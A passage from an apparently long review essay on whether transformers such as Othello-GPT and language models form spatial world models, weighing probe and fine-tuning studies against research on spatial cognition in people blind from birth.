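D-IB = 1 − E<sub>*D*</sub> E<sub>φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)</sub> [*m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*′)]

where the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, and E is an average over datasets or pairs of lists. R-IB measures whether the network *respects* the state by treating equal boards alike, and D-IB whether it *distinguishes* different ones.

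A smaller example is a walker on a line who starts at position 1 and at each step goes left, goes right or stays put. Suppose the first dataset labels position 2 "yes" and position 3 "no", and the second labels both "no".

| Moves | Position | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | yes | no |
| right, right, left | 2 | yes | no |
| right, right | 3 | no | no |
| right, stay, right | 3 | yes | no |

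The first copy makes one mistake, in the last row. Its answers match in one of the two same-position pairs and two of the four different-position pairs. The second copy makes no mistakes, and its answers match in every pair. R-IB is therefore (½ + 1)/2 = 0.75, and D-IB is 1 − (½ + 1)/2 = 0.25.

A perfect learner would score 1 and 0.5 here, because random rules often give different positions the same answer. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which would turn both of our scores into 0.5. Neither score means much alone, because a network that always outputs "yes" gets a perfect R-IB and one that outputs random answers gets a near-perfect D-IB.

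### What the probe found

The Othello transformer scored 0.703 for R-IB, which measures consistency across equal boards, and 0.624 for D-IB, which measures how well the model separates different ones. A transformer fine-tuned in the same way from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to play Othello therefore made the network no more consistent, and worse at separating different boards.

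The trend was clearer for the line of positions. Five types of network did well with two positions, but their scores fell as the line grew to five, and the transformer was always the weakest. At five positions it scored 0.483 and 0.677, compared with 0.782 and 0.921 for an LSTM, a recurrent network. The transformer's top prediction for the next step was still always legal, which makes it striking that it generalised so poorly over one of the simplest possible spaces.

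The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping states by which moves they allowed next. On a line of five positions, the middle three all allow the same moves. In Othello, two boards can allow the same moves if they differ only in a disc that no current capture depends on. To test this, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind and 0.625 on the second, so it was more likely to merge boards that allowed the same moves. All five designs showed this pattern in both the line task and Othello.

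Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often made errors, but many of the wrong boards had exactly the same set of legal moves as the correct board.

The Othello lists in the main test were all orderings of the same ten opening moves, so the results don't show how the network groups boards later in the game. The researchers chose these lists so that a network couldn't succeed just by noticing which squares were full. The scores also depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.862 and 0.363, and with 500 it scored 0.578 and 0.853.

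The same study contains evidence that training on Othello does help with new questions about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to identify which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. Training on Othello also raised accuracy from 85.5% to 96.5% at identifying which half of the board, top or bottom, had more black discs.

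These questions suit a network whose board can be read with weighted sums, because their answers depend on adding up discs. A random answer for each whole board can't in general be computed that way, so the probe may have used the kind of rule for which Othello-GPT's board is least useful. But the success on the top half isn't evidence of a spatial code either, since the fine-tuning examples could have taught the network which 32 labels to count.

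### Why the two Othello results differ

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests suggest that Othello-GPT recovered the game almost perfectly, while the inductive bias probe suggests that a similar network did not learn to rely on board states. The first network, from Li and colleagues, had eight layers and 512 activations per position, and the second had 12 layers and 768. The difference in size probably isn't the main reason for the conflicting results, because both networks play well. The main text of the 2025 probe study reports that top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, but its appendix lists 99.9% for the transformer and at least 99.2% for every other design. Garg measured 99.94% for the original network.

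More importantly, the two studies measure different things. The 2024 tests measure what a fixed network predicts over many moves of a game. Two boards that allow the same moves now will usually allow different ones later, and the network trained on random games told such boards apart almost every time, so it can't have discarded the differences between them. The 2025 probe measures which similarities a network relies on when it has to generalise from a few examples. A network could represent every disc and still treat boards with the same legal moves as alike, because it was trained to produce those moves.

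In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how training could lead to this. They trained an Othello network and compared how accurately probes read squares that affected the current legal moves and squares that didn't. The probes were less accurate on squares that didn't affect the moves at every layer, especially the deeper ones, but still did better than chance. This suggests that the probes aren't just rebuilding the board from the legal moves, although those moves do influence how well the network stores each square.

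Rofin and colleagues then traced which training signals had produced the record of each square. There are three routes:

- The square may help to predict the next move directly.
- It may help with a later move, because attention steps at that move can read the earlier activations.
- It may matter at other points in the game. The network uses the same weights at every move, so weights that learn to track D5 when it matters will also track it when it doesn't.

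The direct signal helped the network represent squares that affected the next move, but had no clear effect on the others. The signal from later moves helped with the other squares, but had no clear effect on those that affected the next move. The signal from shared weights helped with both. Training therefore pushes the network to represent the whole board, with an extra push to emphasise the parts that decide the next move.

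### Whether fine-tuning hides the board

The inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network it is supposed to test. If fine-tuning damages or bypasses the network's internal representation of the board, the probe could miss a representation that was there before.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show that fine-tuning can do something like this. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as an arbitrary code number, without its coordinates. The transformers differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and all were about equally good at predicting the statements.

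Yang and Park then taught the networks a new task, to give the angle between two lines that each connect a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The typical network got 89% of new questions of this kind right. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across networks.

Many networks had learned the task by changing their internal codes for the cities, although the cities' locations had not changed. When Yang and Park added a penalty for changing those codes, networks with poor codes could no longer learn the task well, even within a region, while those with good codes learned it and generalised better. This difference had not shown up under ordinary fine-tuning, because almost every network could fit the examples.

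This makes it plausible that fine-tuning concealed a usable board in Othello, but it doesn't show that it did. It also means that one network of each design is a small sample, since another random start might extrapolate differently. A better probe would test several networks and limit changes to their existing codes, most simply by training only a new final step. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that keeping the old features fixed prevents distortion but makes some new tasks impossible to learn, so a failure would need careful interpretation. If R-IB and D-IB rose sharply under these limits, fine-tuning probably did conceal the board.

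Some evidence also suggests that a decodable state helps with later learning. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes, training some of them to predict the cube's state as well. This extra task made the state easier to decode and edit, and these networks gained more from reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. With the amount of fine-tuning held fixed, probe accuracy strongly predicted the gain. The extra task may also have improved other things, so the better representation of the cube isn't necessarily what helped.

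### When the layout itself matters

The best-known result from the inductive bias probe is in physics. Researchers trained a transformer on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions extremely well. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, the formulas that best fit its answers made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

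Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to the network's poor map of space. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in the input showed that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It had to learn this, as Othello-GPT has to learn which squares are adjacent, and it only partly succeeded. The best linear readout of the tokens' embeddings accounted for 86% of the variation in position, and circular orbits came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map.

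In simpler experiments with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variation grew with the number of tokens *V* and shrank with the amount of data *D*:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *D*<sup>−1.15</sup> *V*<sup>1.33</sup>

By this formula, doubling the number of tokens requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Othello has only 60 tokens, so it should be much easier, though its geometry is less like a smooth line.

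Transformers then received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added during training to make long predictions more stable. Networks given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it. Those given only the most recent positions encoded the gravitational force internally. Both kinds had the map, so the map didn't determine which method they learned.

Yang and Park provide the most direct evidence that spatial organisation can matter for a new task. They added each city's true coordinates to the network's activations throughout both the original training and fine-tuning. Accuracy on angles between cities in different regions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had its own consistent code but the wrong location, accuracy stayed at 17%. The network could still learn the fine-tuning examples with the shuffled codes, as we'd expect of a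 symbolic substitute, but it could extend the task to new combinations of cities only with the correct layout.

Here the researchers supplied the layout, so the experiment shows what a transformer can do with a map but not whether it will learn one. Even a learned map may be hard to extend. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) added 100 invented cities to a similar world and found that including certain tasks in fine-tuning made it harder for networks to fit the new cities into their existing map.

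The same approach would work for Othello. Researchers could fine-tune a network to say whether four squares form a two-by-two block, using examples only from the left half of the board, and then test it on the right half. The capture rules don't mention blocks, so a network with rules over labels would have little to help it with this task. A network that places squares in rows and columns, and can use that arrangement, should need few examples and make few mistakes on the right half.

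## Spatial representations in language models trained on text

Large language models learn from text by people who have seen, walked through and measured the places they write about, whereas Othello-GPT was never given a description of the board. Some of this text states spatial facts, such as "Lyon is south of Paris", and much more of it gives indirect clues, such as driving times, weather and local food. A model can therefore learn spatial knowledge that people gained by perception, much as someone who has never left Europe can know the map of South America.

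Knowledge inherited from text can still be spatial, but it makes correct answers harder to interpret. A model that gives the right direction from Lyon to Paris may be using a layout of France or repeating an answer from its training text.

### Latitude and longitude from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2, a family of text-only models, represents where places are. They gave the models 39,585 names of places around the world, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude.

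Probes on the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in position among places outside their training data. The figure was 86% for places within the United States but only 36% within New York City. Two-layer probes did little better. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions worse. Probes trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked fairly well on that type, so the model doesn't seem to use a separate code for each.

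Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious objection to their own result. The model might represent only which country a place is in, with an unrelated direction for each country. A linear probe could still predict latitude very well by weighting each direction by that country's latitude. The map would then be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place in that country, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Leaving the country out raised the average share from 7% to 16%, where random guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the rest of the world, but not in the right position. This is some evidence against the idea that the model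 has only country labels. But a model might also have labels for larger regions, such as West Africa, which would let a probe place a country it wasn't trained on near its neighbours.

### How much word associations explain

Karkada and colleagues trace map-like codes to which places people mention together. They also prove that linear probes can read coordinates from such codes. If a probe uses only the *r* strongest components of a two-dimensional map, the upper bound on its squared error shrinks roughly as 1/√*r*, so using four times as many components halves the bound.

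Earlier evidence for anything beyond these associations was weak. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found only limited geographic information in the language models of the time, though larger models did better.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the Llama-2 analysis with word embeddings instead of the model's activations. The simplest version averages the embeddings of the words in a place's name. Another uses a separate embedding for each Wikipedia article, so places that share a name have different embeddings. These are learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. No network processes the name in either case. The table compares these embeddings with two language models on the same 5,984 places.

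| What the probe reads | Variation explained (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia article embeddings | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

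Word associations can contain a surprising amount of geographic information. For example, eastern place names have embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while western place names are closer to the names of American universities.

The 91% figure is also less impressive than it sounds. Knowing only each place's country and guessing the average position of that country's places would account for 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% in longitude. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the correct country, the fit improved.

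Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a place's country could predict linearly. A new probe trained on what remained ordered places within countries much better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The model therefore has finer geographic information than the original probe revealed. That probe probably missed it because it could reduce its error most by getting the country right.

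When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than always guessing the average position. But even a model with a good map could fail this test. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the codes follow waves across the map, and a weighted sum fitted to one part of a wave can be badly wrong beyond it.

A layout learned from word associations may still be spatial. Word embeddings can mirror geography to some extent. Whether a language model has a spatial representation depends on whether it uses that layout, and the evidence that it does is thin. Gurnee and Tegmark found neurons that respond to location. Switching one of them off made Llama-2-7B much worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", but switching off a neuron that detects only whether a place is in Europe could have the same effect. Gurnee and Tegmark also changed a "time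 neuron" to shift the decade that the model predicted for a song, book or film, but they did no matching experiment for space.

### "Above", "left of" and "behind"

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied relations between objects instead of places on a map. They combined 61 objects and six relations into prompts such as "The cup is above the table" and gave them to a small Llama-3.2 model. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly from the activations near the end of the sentence. This is unsurprising, since a probe only has to detect the word "above" in the prompt.

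The geometry of the codes is more interesting. If the model treats relations as directions in space, "above" and "below" should have opposite codes, and the code for "diagonally above and right" should point the same way as the sum of the codes for "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues measured this with the cosine of the angle between two codes:

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine between a diagonal's code and the sum of its two parts' codes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For four diagonals, the average was 0.99 after PCA had reduced the activations to a few dimensions, but only 0.40 in the full space. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions would score close to 0, so the sum does resemble the diagonal's code. But it accounts for only about 16% of that code's squared length, and PCA had discarded most of the rest. The resemblance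 may also come from the wording, if the phrase for a diagonal contains the words for its two parts.

To test whether the model uses these codes, Tehenan and colleagues added the direction for a relation to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74% of 600 trials. "Above", "below" and "left" worked every time, but "behind" worked in only 5% of trials. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that longer phrases such as "in front of" are harder to isolate, but this doesn't explain why "behind" failed.

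The score depends only on whether the answer contains the right word, so an edit that made the word "above" more likely would pass. A stronger test would edit the model's activations to place the cup above the table and then ask which object is lower. The model would have to answer "the table", which the edit doesn't directly suggest.

### How well models follow spatial descriptions

Recent frontier models follow a single spatial change almost perfectly but usually make mistakes over long sequences. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules, and a list of events such as moving objects or reflecting a region, all as text. The models had to write out the final grid without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got every cell right in 95% of cases after one event but in only 13% after 64. Across sequences of 8 to 64 events, it got 41% of grids completely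 right and Claude 5 Sonnet got 26%, while none of the other four models got more than 8%. The very newest models were not tested and may do better.

An accuracy of 97% per event would be enough to explain the fall, since 0.97⁶⁴ is about 0.14. The low score may therefore come from occasional errors in a long calculation. A perfect score would not rule out a symbolic substitute either.

The format of a problem can affect a model's performance as much as its length does. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 80–86% of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 16–34% when it laid the maze out as a grid. We would expect the opposite from a system that relies on spatial layout, because a grid shows directly which cells lie next to each other. A list of connections suits a search through pairs of places.

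Changes of viewpoint are particularly hard. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on simple facts about objects but about 23% on questions that required imagining another viewpoint or converting between directions. In every language, every model that did reasonably well on the simple facts scored less than half as high on the viewpoint questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek's score on these questions by 32 percentage points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.

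Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who worked from the text alone, without notes. The speakers scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Skipped questions counted as wrong, which may have lowered the scores. Pan and colleagues suggest that the speakers struggled to hold so much text in working memory. But people can imagine a room from another side, so a low score on this test is poor evidence that a model lacks spatial representations.

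*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with what probes could read from their activations. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 62% of English questions about an object's position after a series of moves, but only 28%, close to chance, of those about orientation after rotations. Probes accounted for 40% of the variation in position but couldn't recover orientation at all. An and colleagues report that changing the spatial information in the activations could change the answers. However, this information faded before the last layers and was encoded differently for different types of task.

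Their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show why decoding and behaviour need separate tests. Probes recovered positions from Llama about as well as from Qwen, but Llama answered only 2% of the position questions correctly. This is so far below chance that the model probably often failed to answer in the required form.

Most leading models now also train on images, so we can't use their scores to determine what models can learn from text alone. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, left GPT-4 out of their main comparison for this reason. The clearest evidence comes from smaller or older text-only models, such as Llama-2 and Pythia. These models are much weaker than today's best, so their failures don't establish the limits of learning from text.

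### Recalling pairs or using a map

A model could answer many questions about geography using a long list of facts about pairs of places, much as Camp's rat plans its route by searching a list.

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested whether a model stores relations stated in a prompt as separate links or as positions in a larger structure. After reading "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", a model might store two links and combine them only when asked how Carol is related to Alice. Or it might place each person in a family tree as it reads, so that its representation of Carol already includes her position two generations below Alice.

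To tell these apart, Qin and colleagues used another prompt, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They took its activations from the second relation onwards and inserted them while the model processed the original prompt. The model should now treat Carol as Alice's sister if Carol's code contained her position relative to Alice, but still as Alice's granddaughter if it contained only her link to Beth.

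Across 11 models and 14 types of task, the answers mostly matched what separate links would predict. In some cases, especially with family trees, they shifted towards what a shared set of positions would predict. The models could also answer when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on familiar families. Qin and colleagues compare the mechanism to a classical symbol-processing machine.

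Qin and colleagues' results are good evidence that models use a symbolic substitute when they read a few new facts. The results fit Lepori and colleagues' finding that models have difficulty using a grid they have just learned from a prompt. But none of Qin and colleagues' tasks involved geography, and a model might organise places quite differently when they appear throughout its training text.

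Experiments on networks trained only on routes offer useful methods. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), researchers edited the position encoded in a network trained on walks through Manhattan. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move changed as predicted in at least one test, so the network uses its encoded position. But the codes for intersections seem to reflect which moves are legal there more strongly than how close the intersections are, so the edits don't show that the network uses a map-like layout. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes another method, deleting the activations for all past moves at a chosen layer. One network no longer needed them from about the eighth layer on, which suggests that it had stored its position, while others seemed to keep computing theirs from the moves.

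Barenholtz suggests testing places whose location conflicts with the words associated with them. Réunion, for example, is an island in the Indian Ocean, but it is part of France, and its people speak French and use the euro. A probe that relies on associations with countries should place it too close to Paris. Correct placement would be better evidence of a map, although the model might still have memorised the island's location as a separate fact.

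Editing a model's internal representations would test more directly whether it uses a map. Researchers could change the representation of Lima so that a probe decodes a position 1,000 km further west, then ask the model for Lima's distance and direction from many other cities. If the model uses a map, all the answers should change to fit the new position, including those for cities that rarely appear in the same text as Lima. If it instead recalls facts about pairs of cities, there is no reason to expect the answers to change together.

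A similar test doesn't require access to the activations. Someone could invent a town, give its distances from three real cities, and ask for its direction from several others. The model would have to answer immediately, because with time to reason it could recall the cities' coordinates and calculate the answer. If its answers all fit a single position, even a slightly wrong one, the model is probably using a map.

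## How people blind from birth represent space

Someone blind from birth may know a building well enough to walk from any room to any other. This knowledge could mirror the building's layout, or it could be a long list of remembered turns, textures and verbal directions. These alternatives are similar to the ones for Othello-GPT. Psychologists have argued about the spatial abilities of blind people since the 1920s.

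The review *Understanding spatial concepts at the geographic scale without the use of vision* (Kitchin, Blades and Golledge, 1997) describes three theories of how people blind from birth understand space. According to the *deficiency* theory, they can't develop a general understanding of space. According to the *inefficiency* theory, they can, but it is poorer because it relies on hearing and touch. According to the *difference* theory, they have the same abilities as sighted people, and any gaps in performance come from things like stress, lack of experience and poor access to information. By the time of the review, most researchers had accepted that people blind from birth can process spatial information, so the remaining debate was between the inefficiency and difference theories.

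*Mental rotation and the frame of reference in blind and sighted individuals* (Carpenter and Eisenberg, 1978) defines a spatial representation as one that contains the relative positions of things within a set of reference coordinates. A visual representation contains this too, but it can also include colour, brightness and the experience of seeing. A person could therefore represent a room spatially without anything like a picture of it.

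### A child's shortcuts

The best-known evidence comes from Kelli, a girl who lost her sight in the first weeks of life. *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child* (Landau, Spelke and Gleitman, 1984) describes eight experiments with Kelli and with sighted children and adults, some of which the researchers first reported in 1981.

In the main experiment, Kelli was 31 months old. The 8-by-10-foot playroom was new to her and contained her mother on a chair, some pillows, a table and a basket of toys. An experimenter led Kelli from her mother to each of the three objects and back, twice. Kelli then had to walk between the objects by herself, along routes nobody had shown her.

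Memory of the earlier walks isn't enough for this. The direct route from the table to the basket is a difference between two known routes:

(table → basket) = (mother → basket) − (mother → table)

Suppose the table is four feet in front of the mother and the basket is four feet to her right. From the table, the basket is four feet to the right and four feet back, so Kelli should head diagonally back and to the right. If the basket were eight feet to the mother's right, Kelli should head more to the right. The correct direction therefore depends on the lengths of the known routes as well as the angle between them.

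Kelli first turned towards the goal in 11 of 12 trials. In eight trials she ended in the 40-degree sector that contained it, compared with about one expected by chance. Her paths wobbled a lot, but just as much as when she walked towards a voice she had just heard, which required no such calculation. Five blindfolded sighted children, aged about three, ended in the right sector in 7.4 of 12 trials on average, and six blindfolded adults in 10.8.

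Landau and colleagues also tested whether something other than knowledge of the layout could have guided her.

| Possible guide | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds or smells in the room | Rotate the whole layout by 90° while Kelli is outside | She first turned towards the goal's new position in 8 of 8 trials |
| Hints from the experimenter | Use an experimenter who doesn't know where the goal is | She reached the goal in 8 of 8 trials |
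| Echoes from the objects | Ask her to find an object without showing her where it is | She ended in the right sector in 2 of 12 trials, and four times walked straight past the object |

Kelli used a map the first time she encountered one, at four and a half. The map was a piece of cardboard with one wooden block marking her own position and another marking the toy basket. After feeling the blocks, she ended up in the right sector in 10 of 13 trials.

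### How much Kelli's routes prove

Landau and colleagues conclude that Kelli's knowledge was abstract, independent of any one sense, and probably Euclidean, meaning that it included distances and angles. The evidence for distances is weak. When Kelli was 43 months old, they asked her to find places that no object marked, so she had to decide when to stop. Her distances were wrong by 27% on average. A child who always walked six feet would have been wrong by only about 15%. On the two longest routes, of 7 and 7.5 feet, Kelli walked only 5 and 4.5 feet. Her directions are better evidence that she knew something about distance, since the right direction depends on it, but the scoring was lenient, accepting any direction within a 40-degree sector.

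In the main experiment, Kelli walked between each pair of objects four times, twice in each direction, so only three of the 12 trials, the first for each pair, tested a completely new route.

Another objection is that Kelli might have used *affine* geometry, a weaker kind that preserves straight and parallel lines but not lengths or angles, as when someone stretches or slants an Othello board. Landau and colleagues reply that the affine solution requires each landmark to be a cluster of distinguishable points, whereas Kelli could also find unmarked places. In *Natural Number and Natural Geometry*, Spelke later divided the geometry that Kelli supposedly had into two systems, an ancient one for distances and directions in places people can move through, and another for the shapes of small objects.

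Kelli was also just one child, and other blind children have done less well. Over 15 months, Bigelow (1991) asked children to point to familiar places in and around their homes. The sighted children easily mastered all four versions of the task, while the totally blind children never did. Pointing through walls at a distant room may be harder than crossing a small playroom, but it better tests whether a child has connected many routes into one layout.

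Kelli's shortcuts are still good evidence that she relied on more than a list of remembered movements. They show that a young blind child can combine routes in a way consistent with their geometry, at least in a small room and with limited precision.

### Turning and scanning shapes by touch

Experiments on *mental rotation* test how people compare shapes at different angles. In Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's original version, people looked at two drawings of block figures and decided whether they showed the same figure or mirror images. Their response time grew steadily with the angle between the figures, as if they were turning one in their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, this result seemed to refute the doctrine that thought depends entirely on language.

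Marmor and Zaback repeated the task by touch in 1976. According to Carpenter and Eisenberg, people blind from birth showed the same general pattern as sighted people but rotated the shapes more slowly. People who had lost their sight at about 15 were in between.

Carpenter and Eisenberg used single letters instead. Twelve blind high-school students felt a "P" or an "F" at one of six angles and judged whether it was normal or reversed. All were blind from birth, though seven reported having had some very limited vision. The results roughly fit a straight line:

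*T* = *a* + *b*θ

Here *T* is the response time, θ is the letter's angle from upright (up to 180°), *a* is the time for an upright letter and *b* is the extra time per degree. Turning the letter upside down added 690 milliseconds for the blind students, about 500 for blindfolded sighted students who felt the letters, and 350 for sighted students who looked at them, so *b* is about 3.8, 2.8 and 1.9 milliseconds per degree, respectively.

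However, the blind students responded to upright letters much faster than the blindfolded students did, probably because they had more practice reading by touch. So slow responses in such tasks can reflect unfamiliar materials as well as a lack of sight.

*Image scanning* measures distance instead of angle. People learn a layout, imagine moving from one place on it to another, and report when they arrive. Kerr (1983) adapted such tasks for people blind from birth in *The role of vision in "visual imagery" experiments*. Their times grew with distance, as sighted people's did, but they were slower. *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps* (Szubielska, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2024) describes later work that found the same relation between time and distance, but less clearly in blind people, especially those blind from birth.

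We'd expect these timing patterns from a code organised like space, but a list of which places are next to each other could also produce them. In a spatial code, getting from one place to another means passing through the places in between. If someone stored only the list, a search through it would take more steps to reach distant places, much like the search by Camp's list-using rat.

Garbis, in *Spatial Representation and Haptic Mental Rotation* (1997), argues for a map-like explanation of scanning but allows that list-like ones remain possible. Garbis's rotation experiment, with eight blind people, was inconclusive. McCormick and Lange, in *Missing images* (2025), still describe the question of whether the mental images of people blind from birth are more like abstract descriptions or pictures as unresolved. A spatial code could be neither, since it must preserve spatial relations but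 doesn't have to look like anything.

### Walking across an imagined clock

Brain scans can provide evidence about how the brain encodes space. In *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people*, Sigismondi, Xu and colleagues (2024) scanned 19 early blind people and 19 blindfolded sighted people while they imagined walking across a clock face. The blind participants had lost their sight before age five and had no visual memories.

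In each trial, participants heard two numbers on a clock face and imagined walking in a straight line from one to the other. They then heard a third number and decided whether it was to their left or right. On a walk from 9 to 1, for example, 4 is on the right. The blind group was correct 92% of the time and the sighted group 95%. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and it became significant when Sigismondi and colleagues left out one unusually inaccurate sighted person.

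High accuracy in this task doesn't prove that anyone imagined a clock face. A symbolic counting rule also gives the right answer every time, although Sigismondi and colleagues describe the question as solvable only by spatial inference. If a participant counts upwards from the first number, with 1 following 12, the numbers that come up before the destination are on the left, and all the others are on the right. From 9 to 1, the count passes 10, 11 and 12, so those are on the left.

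The scans make it unlikely that participants only counted. In a shorter experiment, they heard the same numbers and either imagined walking or did arithmetic with them. In both groups, imagined walking activated several brain regions involved in navigation more strongly than arithmetic did.

### Six directions or four

The more surprising result concerns the *entorhinal cortex*, a region deep in the side of the brain. It contains *grid cells*, neurons that help an animal keep track of its position. Each grid cell fires at many places as the animal moves around. These places form a regular triangular grid, in which each place has six neighbours arranged in a hexagon.

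A brain scanner can't detect single grid cells. It measures changes in blood oxygen, here in cubes three millimetres wide that each contain a great many neurons. But grid cells fire more when someone moves along the main lines of the grid than when they move between them. A hexagonal grid has six such directions, 60° apart, so the signal should rise and fall six times as the direction of travel goes through a full circle. Researchers look for a pattern of the form

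signal(θ) = *b* + *A* cos(*n*(θ − φ))

where θ is the direction of the imagined walk, φ is the orientation of the person's grid, *b* is the average signal and *A* is the strength of the pattern. For a hexagonal grid, *n* = 6. If *n* = 4, the peaks are 90° apart, which suggests a square grid.

The walks covered 24 directions, 15° apart. For each person, Sigismondi and colleagues estimated φ from six of the eight scanning runs and measured *A* in the other two. They repeated this until they had tested every run. Using different runs for the two steps matters because some value of φ will always fit random noise fairly well.

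The sighted group showed the six-fold pattern in the left entorhinal cortex, though not in the right or in both sides combined. The blind group didn't show it anywhere. Instead, they showed a four-fold pattern across both sides, which was significantly stronger than in the sighted group.

Sigismondi and colleagues' results don't show that blind people lack the hexagonal grid. The six-fold signal didn't differ significantly between the blind and sighted groups (*p* = 0.14). It also varied much more among the blind participants, with a standard deviation of 0.96 compared with 0.21, so some of them may have had the usual pattern. The evidence for a four-fold pattern is better, but it came from testing several alternatives after the expected pattern didn't appear. The finding needs to be replicated with more people and a different layout, because all the participants already knew the clock and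 its main axes.

The four-fold pattern may reflect a different way of locating things. *Egocentric* coding locates them relative to one's own body, as in "the door is behind me on the left". *Allocentric* coding locates them relative to each other or to a fixed map, as in "the door is opposite the window". Blind participants reported relying more on remembered routes in everyday life, and most said they mentally turned the clock to put the start or end of the walk in front of them. During navigation, they also showed more activity in a part of the right parietal cortex involved in egocentric coding. Those with more activity there tended to have a stronger four-fold pattern. If people think mainly in terms of front, back, left and right, four directions 90° apart might well stand out.

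Two earlier studies also found four-fold patterns in sighted people, one as they navigated a maze with barriers and the other as they retraced someone else's path. The pattern therefore seems to depend on how people navigate and not only on whether they can see.

If the result holds up, it suggests that a code with a different geometry can support nearly the same spatial competence. Researchers who looked only for six-fold symmetry would have found no grid-like code in the blind group. Searching a neural network only for rows and columns could likewise miss a spatial code organized in another way.

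It is less clear whether either group relied on its grid-like code to answer the questions. People with a stronger six-fold pattern weren't more accurate on the clock task. In another test, blindfolded participants followed paths on half a tennis court and estimated the distance and direction back to the start. The blind group did somewhat worse, and neither pattern reliably predicted who did well. It is also unclear whether Othello-GPT relies on its internal geometry.

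### The same regions, perhaps with different codes

Brain activity in blind and sighted people also overlaps in tasks other than the clock task. *Neural substrates of spatial processing and navigation in blindness* (Bleau, Paré and colleagues, 2022) combined 31 imaging studies of tasks that involved touch or hearing, to find where in the brain the studies reported activity more consistently than chance would produce. Early blind and sighted people used the same networks, including the posterior parietal cortex and the hippocampal complex, which is important for memory and navigation. Blind people also used parts of the brain that normally process vision.

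Bleau and colleagues take this as support for the *amodality hypothesis*, which says that people can build spatial representations from many senses and store them in a format that isn't specific to any one sense. The hypothesis is about format and doesn't imply that someone who gained sight would immediately recognise shapes by eye.

But two groups can use the same regions and still represent space differently, as the clock study suggests. The meta-analysis couldn't have found such a difference, because it included only studies that measured where activity increased, not those that analysed patterns of activity within a region. Its result is good evidence that blind people use the brain's ordinary navigation system, but weak evidence that their codes for space have the same geometry as sighted people's.

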